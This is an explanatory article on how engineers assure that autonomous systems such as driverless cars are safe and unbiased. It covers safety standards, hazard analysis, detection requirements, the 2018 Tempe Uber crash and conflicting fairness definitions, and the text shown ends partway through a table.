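# Assuring that autonomous systems are safe and unbiased

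## What assurance means for a machine that acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in its surroundings without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example; others include delivery drones, some medical devices and weapons that select their own targets. Because these machines can injure people, their makers have to give regulators, buyers and the public good reason to believe the machines are safe. They must also show that the machines do not put some groups of people at greater risk than others. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety or lack of bias.

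Assurance is weaker than a guarantee. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, advises developers to gather evidence that supports the system and also to try to make it misbehave. The guide warns that developers who find no evidence against their system have probably not looked hard enough.

Some autonomous systems, such as London's Docklands Light Railway, have run safely for decades. On that railway, barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls every train. Driverless cars on public roads have no such protection, and their goals are harder to write down. A person told to drive from York to London fills in thousands of unstated details, such as giving way to an ambulance. The developers of a driverless car have to hand those details over to the machine.

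### One decision of a driverless car

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. "Understand" here means only that software computes a description of the surroundings from sensor readings.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 30 metres ahead. The car's camera records a grid of pixels, and its lidar, a laser scanner, records distances. Software turns these readings into a model of the scene, in which a pedestrian 30 metres away is walking from left to right. A planning program compares the available manoeuvres and selects braking. The brakes slow the car, the scene changes, and the cycle starts again.

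A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, usually performs the step from pixels to "pedestrian". Most learned components are neural networks, programs containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels that people have given to example images. Developers can also use learned components for planning, or combine them with conventional code at either step. McDermid and colleagues therefore recommend analysing errors in the car's model of the scene separately from decisions that would be dangerous even if that model were perfect.

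A component's error rate does not translate directly into safety. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 16 metres, which it covers in about 1.2 seconds. If the network processes ten images a second, it can miss the pedestrian in one image without harm, but if it misses the pedestrian in a dozen images in a row, the car cannot stop in time. If the network's miss rate (the share of real pedestrians it fails to detect) is 10% per image and each miss is independent of the last, the chance of a dozen misses in a row is one in a trillion. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and a network that misses someone in a dark coat in one image will probably miss the same person in the next. An engineer cannot tell from the 10% figure alone whether the misses are independent or come in runs.

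For this reason *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the record of a week-long expert seminar, treats safety as a property of the whole system. A learned component has performance but not safety, and the participants found that engineers still lack a systematic method for deriving one from the other.

### The basic vocabulary

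Safety engineers use several everyday words in narrow senses.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances | The car follows another vehicle too closely |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | One injury from a rear-end collision per 10 million hours of driving |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all protective measures are in place | Rear-end injuries that still occur with emergency braking fitted |
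| Operational design domain | The stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, users) in which the system is meant to work | City streets, up to 50 km/h, no snow |
| Verification | Checking that the system meets its written requirements | Engineers measure whether the car stops within the required 14 metres |
| Validation | Checking that those requirements, once met, give the result wanted in the real world | Engineers study whether 14 metres is short enough on real streets |
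| Assurance | The work of producing justified confidence that a system has a stated property | The maker assembles test results and the argument that connects them to "safe" |
| Disparity | A measured difference in error or harm between groups of people | The network misses 2% of adults and 5% of children |

A system can be hazardous even when none of its parts is broken. The main safety standard for automotive electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a working camera feeds a network that cannot recognise a person in a wheelchair.

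Risk also has to be multiplied by exposure, meaning how many systems are in use and for how long. At one injury per 10 million hours, a prototype that drives for 1,000 hours has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would injure about three people annually at the same rate.

The operational design domain matters because every safety claim covers only the conditions within it. The experts in Troubitsyna and colleagues' seminar said that these domains are poorly specified and inconsistent across the industry, which they called a critical issue.

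### How engineers assure software that people wrote

The conventional method is strictest for aircraft software, where the main standard is DO-178C, published in 2011. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

The method is a chain of documents, each more detailed than the last. For example, an aircraft might be required to warn the crew if they are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers refine this into a high-level software requirement, such as sounding an alarm within one second whenever altitude is below 800 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. They refine that into low-level requirements, such as reading the altitude ten times a second and comparing it with 800 feet, and programmers turn these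 into source code. Someone checks that each new document correctly implements the one above it. Trace links let an inspector go from any line of code to the requirement it serves, or from a requirement to its code and tests.

Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests have run. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line is unnecessary. The amount of checking depends on the worst outcome a software fault could cause. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them. Level D software, whose failure would be minor, must meet 26. Level E software, which cannot affect safety, has no objectives to meet.

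*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US regulator, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. The core of the argument is that if the high-level requirements faithfully refine what the aircraft needs from its software, and the finished program satisfies those requirements, then the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety. This argument establishes that the program is correct. However, DO-178C helps engineers implement requirements accurately even when the requirements are bad. Correctness amounts to safety only because a separate process, outside the standard, analyses the aircraft's hazards and supplies good requirements.

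That dependence affects how much the standard's famous record can show about safety. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. This impressive record counts only cases where software did not do what its requirements stated. It does not count it as a failure when a program pushes an aircraft's nose down because its requirements specified relying on a single sensor and that sensor was broken.

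Holloway and Graydon also found that neither the standard nor its official commentary explains why most of the objectives are sufficient. The committee that wrote the standard largely agreed on what to require but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about the reasons. Decades of experience with conventional code make up for the missing explanations. An engineer adapting the objectives to a new kind of software has no comparable experience or written reasons to rely on.

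### Why learning from data breaks the chain

The chain starts from a written specification, but for many tasks that autonomous systems perform, nobody can write one. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A rule requiring two legs and an upright posture would exclude a wheelchair user and a toddler who has fallen over, while looser rules would include statues and people on posters. Human categories like this depend partly on examples, which is why developers train networks on examples.

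Salay and Czarnecki reject treating the training images as the specification, because a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, and the images cover only some of them. The images may not represent the streets where the car will drive, and dangerous situations are often rare in them. Good performance on the training images also does not verify the network, because training adjusts it to fit those images.

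Trace links also fail for neural networks. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asks whether the link from "stop for crossing pedestrians" should end at particular weights in the network or at a set of a million images of pedestrians. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that engineers can link a requirement to training data and test cases, but usually not to the elements of the network that fulfil it. They can therefore show that the network handles particular examples, but not that it meets the requirement in general.

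Code coverage also loses most of its meaning for a neural network. The program that runs the network is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a single image can exercise nearly every line and still leave most of what the network has learned untested.

According to a European aviation study quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the link between requirements and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic". A network whose weights no longer change will normally give the same output each time it receives the same image, so randomness is not the main difficulty. But engineers cannot work out from the requirements what the network will output for a slightly different image.

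Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the conventional software methods in ISO 26262 remains usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. When there is a specification but people cannot interpret the program, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector usually has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply to it.

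Engineers can recover part of the loss by writing partial specifications. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall, which lets conventional code discard some false detections. The rule doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian. McDermid and colleagues are more optimistic, and see autonomy as supplementing established safety engineering without overturning it. They have a good case for the system as a whole, because engineers can still list hazards and remove single points of failure. But inside the learned component, statistical evidence must replace much of the old chain.

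Aviation has not yet agreed on how to make that replacement. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working since 2019 on ED-324, guidance for machine learning. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, describes the planned process as two linked rounds of work, in which engineers first design and validate the model, then implement and verify it on the hardware that will fly. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft in December 2026, with publication due on the last day of the month.

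### Three claims that "safe" can hide

A maker who calls a system safe may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the system is safe on average over all its use. The second is that it is safe in each foreseeable situation, including rare ones such as a child running out at dusk in heavy rain. The third is that it is equally safe for different people.

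The invented figures below compare human drivers with a driverless fleet over the same number of pedestrian crossings.

| Pedestrians | Crossings | Collisions, human drivers | Collisions, driverless cars | Driverless collisions per million crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9 million | 90 | 36 | 4 |
| Children | 1 million | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| All | 10 million | 100 | 50 | 5 |

The fleet halves the number of collisions, so on average it is safer than human drivers. But a child's risk per crossing is three and a half times an adult's, and the fleet hits more children than human drivers did. This doesn't show in the average because adults make nine in ten crossings.

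If the true rate for children were still 10 per million, as with human drivers, 14 or more collisions would occur about one time in seven, so the apparent worsening for children may be due to chance. If the rate were 4 per million, the same as for adults, 14 or more would occur less than once in ten thousand times, so chance is very unlikely to explain the disparity between children and adults. Whether that disparity counts as bias depends on the definition of fairness that the maker or regulator has chosen.

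Averages hide dangerous situations in the same way. The overall rate is the sum of each situation's rate multiplied by its share of all crossings. If every situation stays below a limit, the average must too, but the average can also stay below the limit when one situation exceeds it. If the limit is 10 collisions per million crossings and 2% of crossings take place in heavy rain, the rate in rain could reach 10 ÷ 0.02, or 500 per million, before it alone pushed the average past the limit.

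Equal safety is also separate from meeting a safety limit. If the limit were 20 per million for everyone, the fleet in the table would meet it for both adults and children but still hit them at very different rates. A car that hit both groups at 30 per million would treat them equally but be three times as dangerous as a human driver.

Making any of these claims checkable by others takes a long series of steps. Developers set a target for acceptable risk and derive requirements from it, then define "unbiased" and measure disparities against that definition. They prove what they can about the neural networks mathematically, add monitors and fallback behaviour for what they cannot prove, and work out how much testing the remaining claims need. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which regulators or independent assessors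 may examine. After release, developers have to watch for failures and show that each repair works. Published ethical principles set expectations for all these steps, and engineering results show how far developers have met them.

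## Setting a safety target and deriving requirements from it

A test cannot show that a car is unsafe until somebody has said how much risk is acceptable and what the car must do to stay within that limit. Developers first choose an acceptance criterion, which is the threshold a risk must meet before the system may be used. They then list the hazards that could push the risk past that threshold. For each hazard, they write requirements for the whole vehicle and then for its parts, until every requirement contains something an engineer can measure.

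### Five criteria for "safe enough"

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on failure rates. On a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 driverless cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would have one such failure about every 33 years.

British safety law requires companies to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company must adopt a protective measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Suppose an extra lidar on every car in a fleet would cost £6 million and prevent two deaths, and the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million. The cost is one and a half times the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the company must fit the lidar. If the lidar cost £100 million, 25 times the benefit, the company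 would not have to fit it. The law doesn't set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the cases in between are a matter of judgement.

Two further criteria compare the system with human drivers. UN rules on automated driving use the first, which requires the system to do no worse than a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. The second requires the system to cause less total harm than human drivers as a whole, including those who are drunk or texting.

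The last criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety. A risk is unreasonable if society would not accept it in the given context. Since 1966, US law has provided for protecting the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" from badly designed vehicles, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

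The same system can pass one of these criteria and fail another. In the invented example described earlier, driverless cars hit 50 pedestrians where human drivers hit 100, but they hit 14 children where human drivers hit 10. The fleet passes on total harm. It also meets a limit of 10 collisions per million crossings on average, but fails if the regulator applies the limit to children separately. Under ALARP, the verdict depends on whether an affordable change would prevent some of the 50 collisions. Under the careful-driver criterion, assessors have to examine each collision. They would count it against the fleet if a car hit a child standing in plain view, but not if the child ran out between parked vans five metres ahead.

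| Criterion | What it permits that another forbids | What it forbids that another permits |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical failure rate | Leaving out a cheap protection once the rate is below the limit | A system much safer than people whose rate is still above the limit |
| As low as reasonably practicable | A danger that careful drivers avoid, if removing it would cost grossly too much | Leaving out a cheap protection, however low the risk already is |
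| Competent and careful driver | A collision that no careful driver could avoid, even if a better sensor could | A mistake that no careful driver would make, even if total collisions fall |
| Lower total harm | More harm to children, if harm to adults falls by more | Any rise in total harm, even if no careful driver could have avoided the accidents |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | A risk above a numerical limit, if society accepts it for the benefits | A risk that society finds intolerable, even if the total harm is low |

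A target of matching a competent human must also specify which human, because competent people perform differently. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine-learning component that sorts eye patients by urgency. It labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times. One specialist made the same error 20 times on the same cases, but results varied among the eight specialists who took the test.

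The same guidance points out that human drivers interpret vague standards, such as taking reasonable care, as they drive. The designers of a driverless car have to interpret these standards in advance and write them as thresholds.

Engineers have no agreed method for choosing the criterion. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why "sufficiently safe" is hard to define. People may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, autonomy introduces new risks while removing old ones, and the definition has to settle ethical questions. They take the criterion as an input to their method and assume that someone else has found an acceptable one.

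### Finding the hazards

Engineers use three main methods to find hazards, because a system can cause harm through a fault, a poor design or parts that work badly together.

Engineers follow ISO 26262 for faults. They rate each possible malfunction in each driving situation for severity (S1 to S3), for how often the situation occurs (E1 to E4) and for how hard the driver or others would find it to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development. The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three numbers: a total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Losing the brakes in town traffic could kill someone and could happen on any trip, so it rates S3 and E4. If an attentive driver could normally still avoid a collision, the rating is C2 and the level is C. Without a driver, the same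 fault rates C3 and the level rises to D.

To address hazards caused by poor design, engineers follow ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). They look for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that would trigger them, such as a low sun that hides a pedestrian from a camera. Then they improve the design or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. The standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. Engineers can measure and reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, but they have to search for the unknown ones and estimate how many they have not found. The standard covers most errors made by learned components.

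System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, deals with unsafe interactions. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give the command when it is needed
- the controller gives the command when it creates a hazard
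- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long

Finally, they work out what could lead to each of these. In a test car with a safety operator, for example, the software might not brake because its designers expected the operator to act, while the operator waits for the software to brake. Neither has a fault, so an analysis of faults would miss the problem.

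### Calculating a detection distance

Suppose the analysis has identified the hazard of a car failing to stop for someone on a crossing. Engineers can calculate how early the car must detect that person. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay between the pedestrian becoming detectable and the brakes acting, and a is the braking deceleration. At 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 6.7 metres before it starts to slow and another 15.0 metres while braking, or about 21.7 metres in all.

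Detection at 20 metres is therefore too late, and the car would still be moving at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) when it reached the pedestrian. Each additional 0.3 seconds of delay adds 4 metres to the stopping distance. If the detector examines ten images a second, waiting for three more images to confirm a detection would add 0.3 seconds.

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 29 metres. At twice the original speed on a dry road, it needs 73 metres, because the braking part of the distance grows with the square of the speed. The detection requirement therefore depends on the operational design domain, and a developer who raises the domain's speed limit has to recalculate the requirement.

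The resulting requirement is testable: at speeds up to 13.4 m/s on dry roads, the car shall detect any pedestrian on the crossing from at least 22 metres away and begin braking within 0.5 seconds. This leaves a margin of only about 30 centimetres, so a real developer would add more.

### From the vehicle to the detector

SACE and AMLAS, both from the University of York, organise this work for a complete system. Hawkins and colleagues divide SACE, which covers the whole vehicle, into eight stages:

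1. Define the operating context, meaning the conditions and scenarios in which the system will work.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, including those that the system's own decisions create.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control those scenarios.
4. Turn that concept into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Justify the design at each level.
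6. Find the hazardous failures that the design could introduce, and plan protection against them.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended context, including how the system recognises the boundary and what it does there.
8. Verify the system.

SACE ends at the requirements for subsystems. AMLAS covers any learned component in those subsystems and has six stages, which developers repeat as they find problems.

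| AMLAS stage | What the developers do | Example for a pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the learned component must meet | Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable performance and robustness | Find each person's position to within 50 cm, in any pose |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check separate data for development, internal testing and verification | Include every type of crossing and pedestrian in the operational design domain |
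| 4. Learning | Train several candidate models and choose one using the internal test data | Weigh missed pedestrians against false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test the model on data its developers have not seen | Concentrate on difficult cases such as fog and partly hidden people |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and check that the system still meets its safety requirements | Test whether the whole car stops |

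*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) gives the crossing example in most detail. It begins with the requirement that the car "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". The car drives in daylight on British roads and has a camera that takes 30 images a second. The detector must find pedestrians from 50 metres away, miss a person in no more than one image in five, and place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must do this throughout the operational design domain and despite defined failures, such as a scratched lens.

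The 50-metre figure shows why such numbers need checking. Gauerhof and colleagues derive it from a car that is travelling at 60 km/h and can comfortably slow by 20 km/h every second. By the formula above, that car stops in three seconds and 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres only if it kept its full speed for all three seconds. The larger figure is safer because it leaves 1.5 seconds for detection and decision. But people farther away look smaller and are harder to detect, so the requirement could rule out a detector that was good enough.

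The "one image in five" rule also needs tighter wording. Its justification is that the next component ignores changes that last for a single image. The rule fits this justification only if testers apply it to every run of five consecutive images, so that it never permits two misses in a row. If they average the misses over a whole second, it permits six in a row.

Another example requirement in AMLAS is that the detector identify any person present "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy means the share of images the detector classifies correctly, and people appear in only 5% of images, a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and require developers to choose measures that relate to the safety-critical outputs. Here, that would mean separate limits for the miss rate and for false alarms.

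*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* connects these percentages to an acceptance criterion. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car that must obey stop signs. They take the number of signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles and divide it by the number the car would meet in that distance. If, for instance, a driver misses one of the 500 signs passed in 10,000 miles, the car may miss 0.2% of signs. They then consider how many images the car needs to recognise a sign and how far away it must begin braking, and arrive at three requirements. Within 80 metres, the detector must find the sign in 95% of images. It may report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They do not give the figures that lead to the 95%.

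At 13.4 m/s, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. In that time, a camera taking 30 images a second records about 180, and the detector is allowed to miss the object in nine of them. If all nine misses are consecutive, the car loses 0.3 seconds, or 4 metres. The limit on false detections, 1% of images, is looser than it appears because it allows about 18 a minute. That rate is acceptable only if the car's planning software waits for several detections before braking and false detections seldom occur in consecutive images.

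The final step is to require the model to have a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. No general formula converts 0.90 into 95% of images or 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues therefore say that developers must show that a model with this score also meets the three earlier requirements.

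### Requirements on the data

Developers must also write requirements for the detector's training data. AMLAS sorts these into four kinds: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the British crossing, relevant images show roads with British types of crossing, seen from a car. A complete set covers the weather, lighting, distances and pedestrians in the operational design domain. A balanced set has comparable numbers of examples for each relevant group and condition.

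The accuracy requirements follow from the 50-centimetre rule. People draw a box around each pedestrian in the images, and testers measure the detector against those boxes. Every box must contain the whole person, because if a box left out an arm, a detector could pass while its true error was larger than 50 centimetres. No box may be more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension, because an oversized box would mark empty road as occupied.

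Gauerhof and colleagues found that JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, failed to meet many of their requirements. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and included no British crossings, fog or running pedestrians. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The videos also showed no people with disabilities and lacked people with different skin colours. A detector trained and tested on these videos could score well even if it often missed the kinds of people absent from them.

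They also trained a detector on the videos. Its miss rate, averaged over several settings for false alarms, was 8% for unobscured pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall in the image, but 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. The detector therefore performed worst on small figures, which matter most when pedestrians must be detected from far away. They could not test the "one image in five" rule because they lacked software to follow a person from image to image.

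Complete coverage is rarely possible. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a detector of 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction. They ask developers to identify the missing combinations and explain why each gap is acceptable.

AMLAS has users in several industries. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page lists published cases on a wildfire-detecting satellite, an emergency brake and an AI system for treating sepsis. The wildfire team applied the method to a simulated mission. These cases are evidence that engineers can use the method, but they do not measure whether systems developed with it have fewer accidents.

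### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
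| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, first as stationary and then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, identified an emergency and held back braking for one second |
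| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 19.8 m/s. It needed about 43 metres to stop, assuming the same delay and braking as in the calculation above.

The software failed to predict where she was going. It assigned goals to the objects it tracked, such as continuing along a lane, but its designers had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

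When the car identified the emergency, 1.2 seconds remained before impact, and limits on its braking prevented it from stopping in time. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase at 5 m/s² per second, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if doing so could soften a collision but not prevent it.

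Investigators found no sensor or system failures, so an analysis limited to faults would not have revealed the problem. It was the kind of design weakness that ISO 21448 covers, though ISO had not yet published that standard. People at Uber knew about the triggering condition, which was pedestrians crossing the road away from crossings. The company trained its operators to watch for them, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. But nobody had turned that knowledge into a software requirement. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

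STPA would have drawn attention to the one-second pause. Uber introduced it because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking, and relied on the operator to brake if the danger was real. But the software didn't warn her when the pause began. Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

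The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The car therefore failed the careful-driver criterion, even though Arizona law required the pedestrian to give way.

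Uber later changed the software so that it could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere and kept each object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also removed the pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time.

Gauerhof and colleagues' crossing example, published two years after the crash, also assumes that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues state openly that this is a simplification, so a reviewer can object to it. To use their requirements for a car on ordinary city streets, a developer would have to drop the assumption and derive new requirements for people who step into the road elsewhere.

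## Deciding what "unbiased" means, and which definitions conflict

Developers can test a requirement that a car detect pedestrians from 22 metres away because it contains a number, but they cannot test a requirement that the car be unbiased until they decide which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a difference to allow. They have many measures to choose from, and researchers have proved that some of these usually cannot be equal for two groups at the same time.

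### Four meanings of "bias"

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral or legal, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is biased. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, covers several standards at once. It applies the term to performance that is "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" because of attributes such as race or gender. To test a system against this definition, a tester would have to know which of those properties to measure.

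Statisticians call a system biased if its estimates are wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a system might examine photographs of the retina and refer patients to a specialist without a doctor approving each referral. If it puts the average chance of disease at 12% among patients of whom 10% are ill, its bias is 2 percentage points. This kind of bias can be zero overall even if the system overestimates the risk for women and underestimates it for men by the same amount.

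Engineers who test such systems often mean unequal error, such as missing 5% of ill men and 15% of ill women.

A third meaning is unequal outcomes, whether or not the system made any errors. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Under this rule, a selection rate for a protected group that is less than 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. The retina system would fail the rule if it referred 20% of one group and 10% of another, even if the disease were twice as common in the first group and every referral were correct.

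Lawyers also use "bias" for unjustified reliance on a trait. Under the rule against this, which course notes from the University of Toronto call anti-classification, a system may not use a protected trait or anything that stands in for it, and two people who differ only in that trait should get the same output. For the retina system, a postcode might stand in for ethnicity. But leaving out a trait can make predictions worse. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the same measurements indicate different risks in different groups, a model that uses a patient's group should predict better than one that does not. Whether relying on the trait is then justified is a legal and ethical question that cannot be answered by measuring error rates.

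### The definitions and their formulas

Most definitions that compare groups use four counts. True positives (TP) are ill patients the system refers, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it misses. False positives (FP), or false alarms, are healthy patients it refers, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it does not refer. N is the number of patients in the group.

| Definition | Formula | Question it answers |
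|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) / N is the same in each group | What share of all patients does the system refer? |
| Equal miss rates | FNR = FN / (TP + FN) is the same in each group | What share of ill patients does it miss? |
| Equal false-alarm rates | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) is the same in each group | What share of healthy patients does it refer? |
| Equal predictive value | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) is the same in each group | What share of referred patients are ill? |
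| Calibration | In each group, a share s of the patients with score s are ill | Does a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of illness for everyone? |
| Individual fairness | The scores of patients x and y differ by no more than d(x, y) | Do similar patients get similar scores? |

In the last row, d(x, y) measures how different two patients are for the purpose at hand. It should be near zero for two patients with similar retinas and different incomes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call individual fairness a stronger notion than the group definitions, but point out that someone outside the system has to supply this measure. Engineers cannot test individual fairness until someone supplies d, and people who disagree about what is fair will probably disagree about d too.

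Developers also have to say whether they will express a disparity as a difference or a ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses ratios but notes that differences are more common. The choice can change which of two disparities is larger. Miss rates of 1% and 3% differ by 2 percentage points, while miss rates of 40% and 50% differ by 10, so the second disparity is larger as a difference. The first is larger as a ratio, at 3 compared with 1.25.

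### Why the definitions conflict

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how, by the 1970s, researchers had shown that several definitions of a fair exam or hiring test conflict. The modern study of such conflicts grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. COMPAS does not use a defendant's race, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the figures, but ProPublica had looked at defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe had looked at defendants labelled high-risk.

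*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained the dispute with one equation, which follows from the definitions above. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the condition.

1. Out of N people, pN have the condition, and the system detects TP = pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. Because PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false alarms is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
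3. The other (1 − p)N people do not have the condition, so the false-alarm rate is FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Putting the first two steps into the third gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a system has the same positive predictive value and miss rate in two groups, but the condition is more common in one of them, its false-alarm rates must differ. Suppose the retina system has a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.1 in both groups, and examines 10,000 people from each.

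| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
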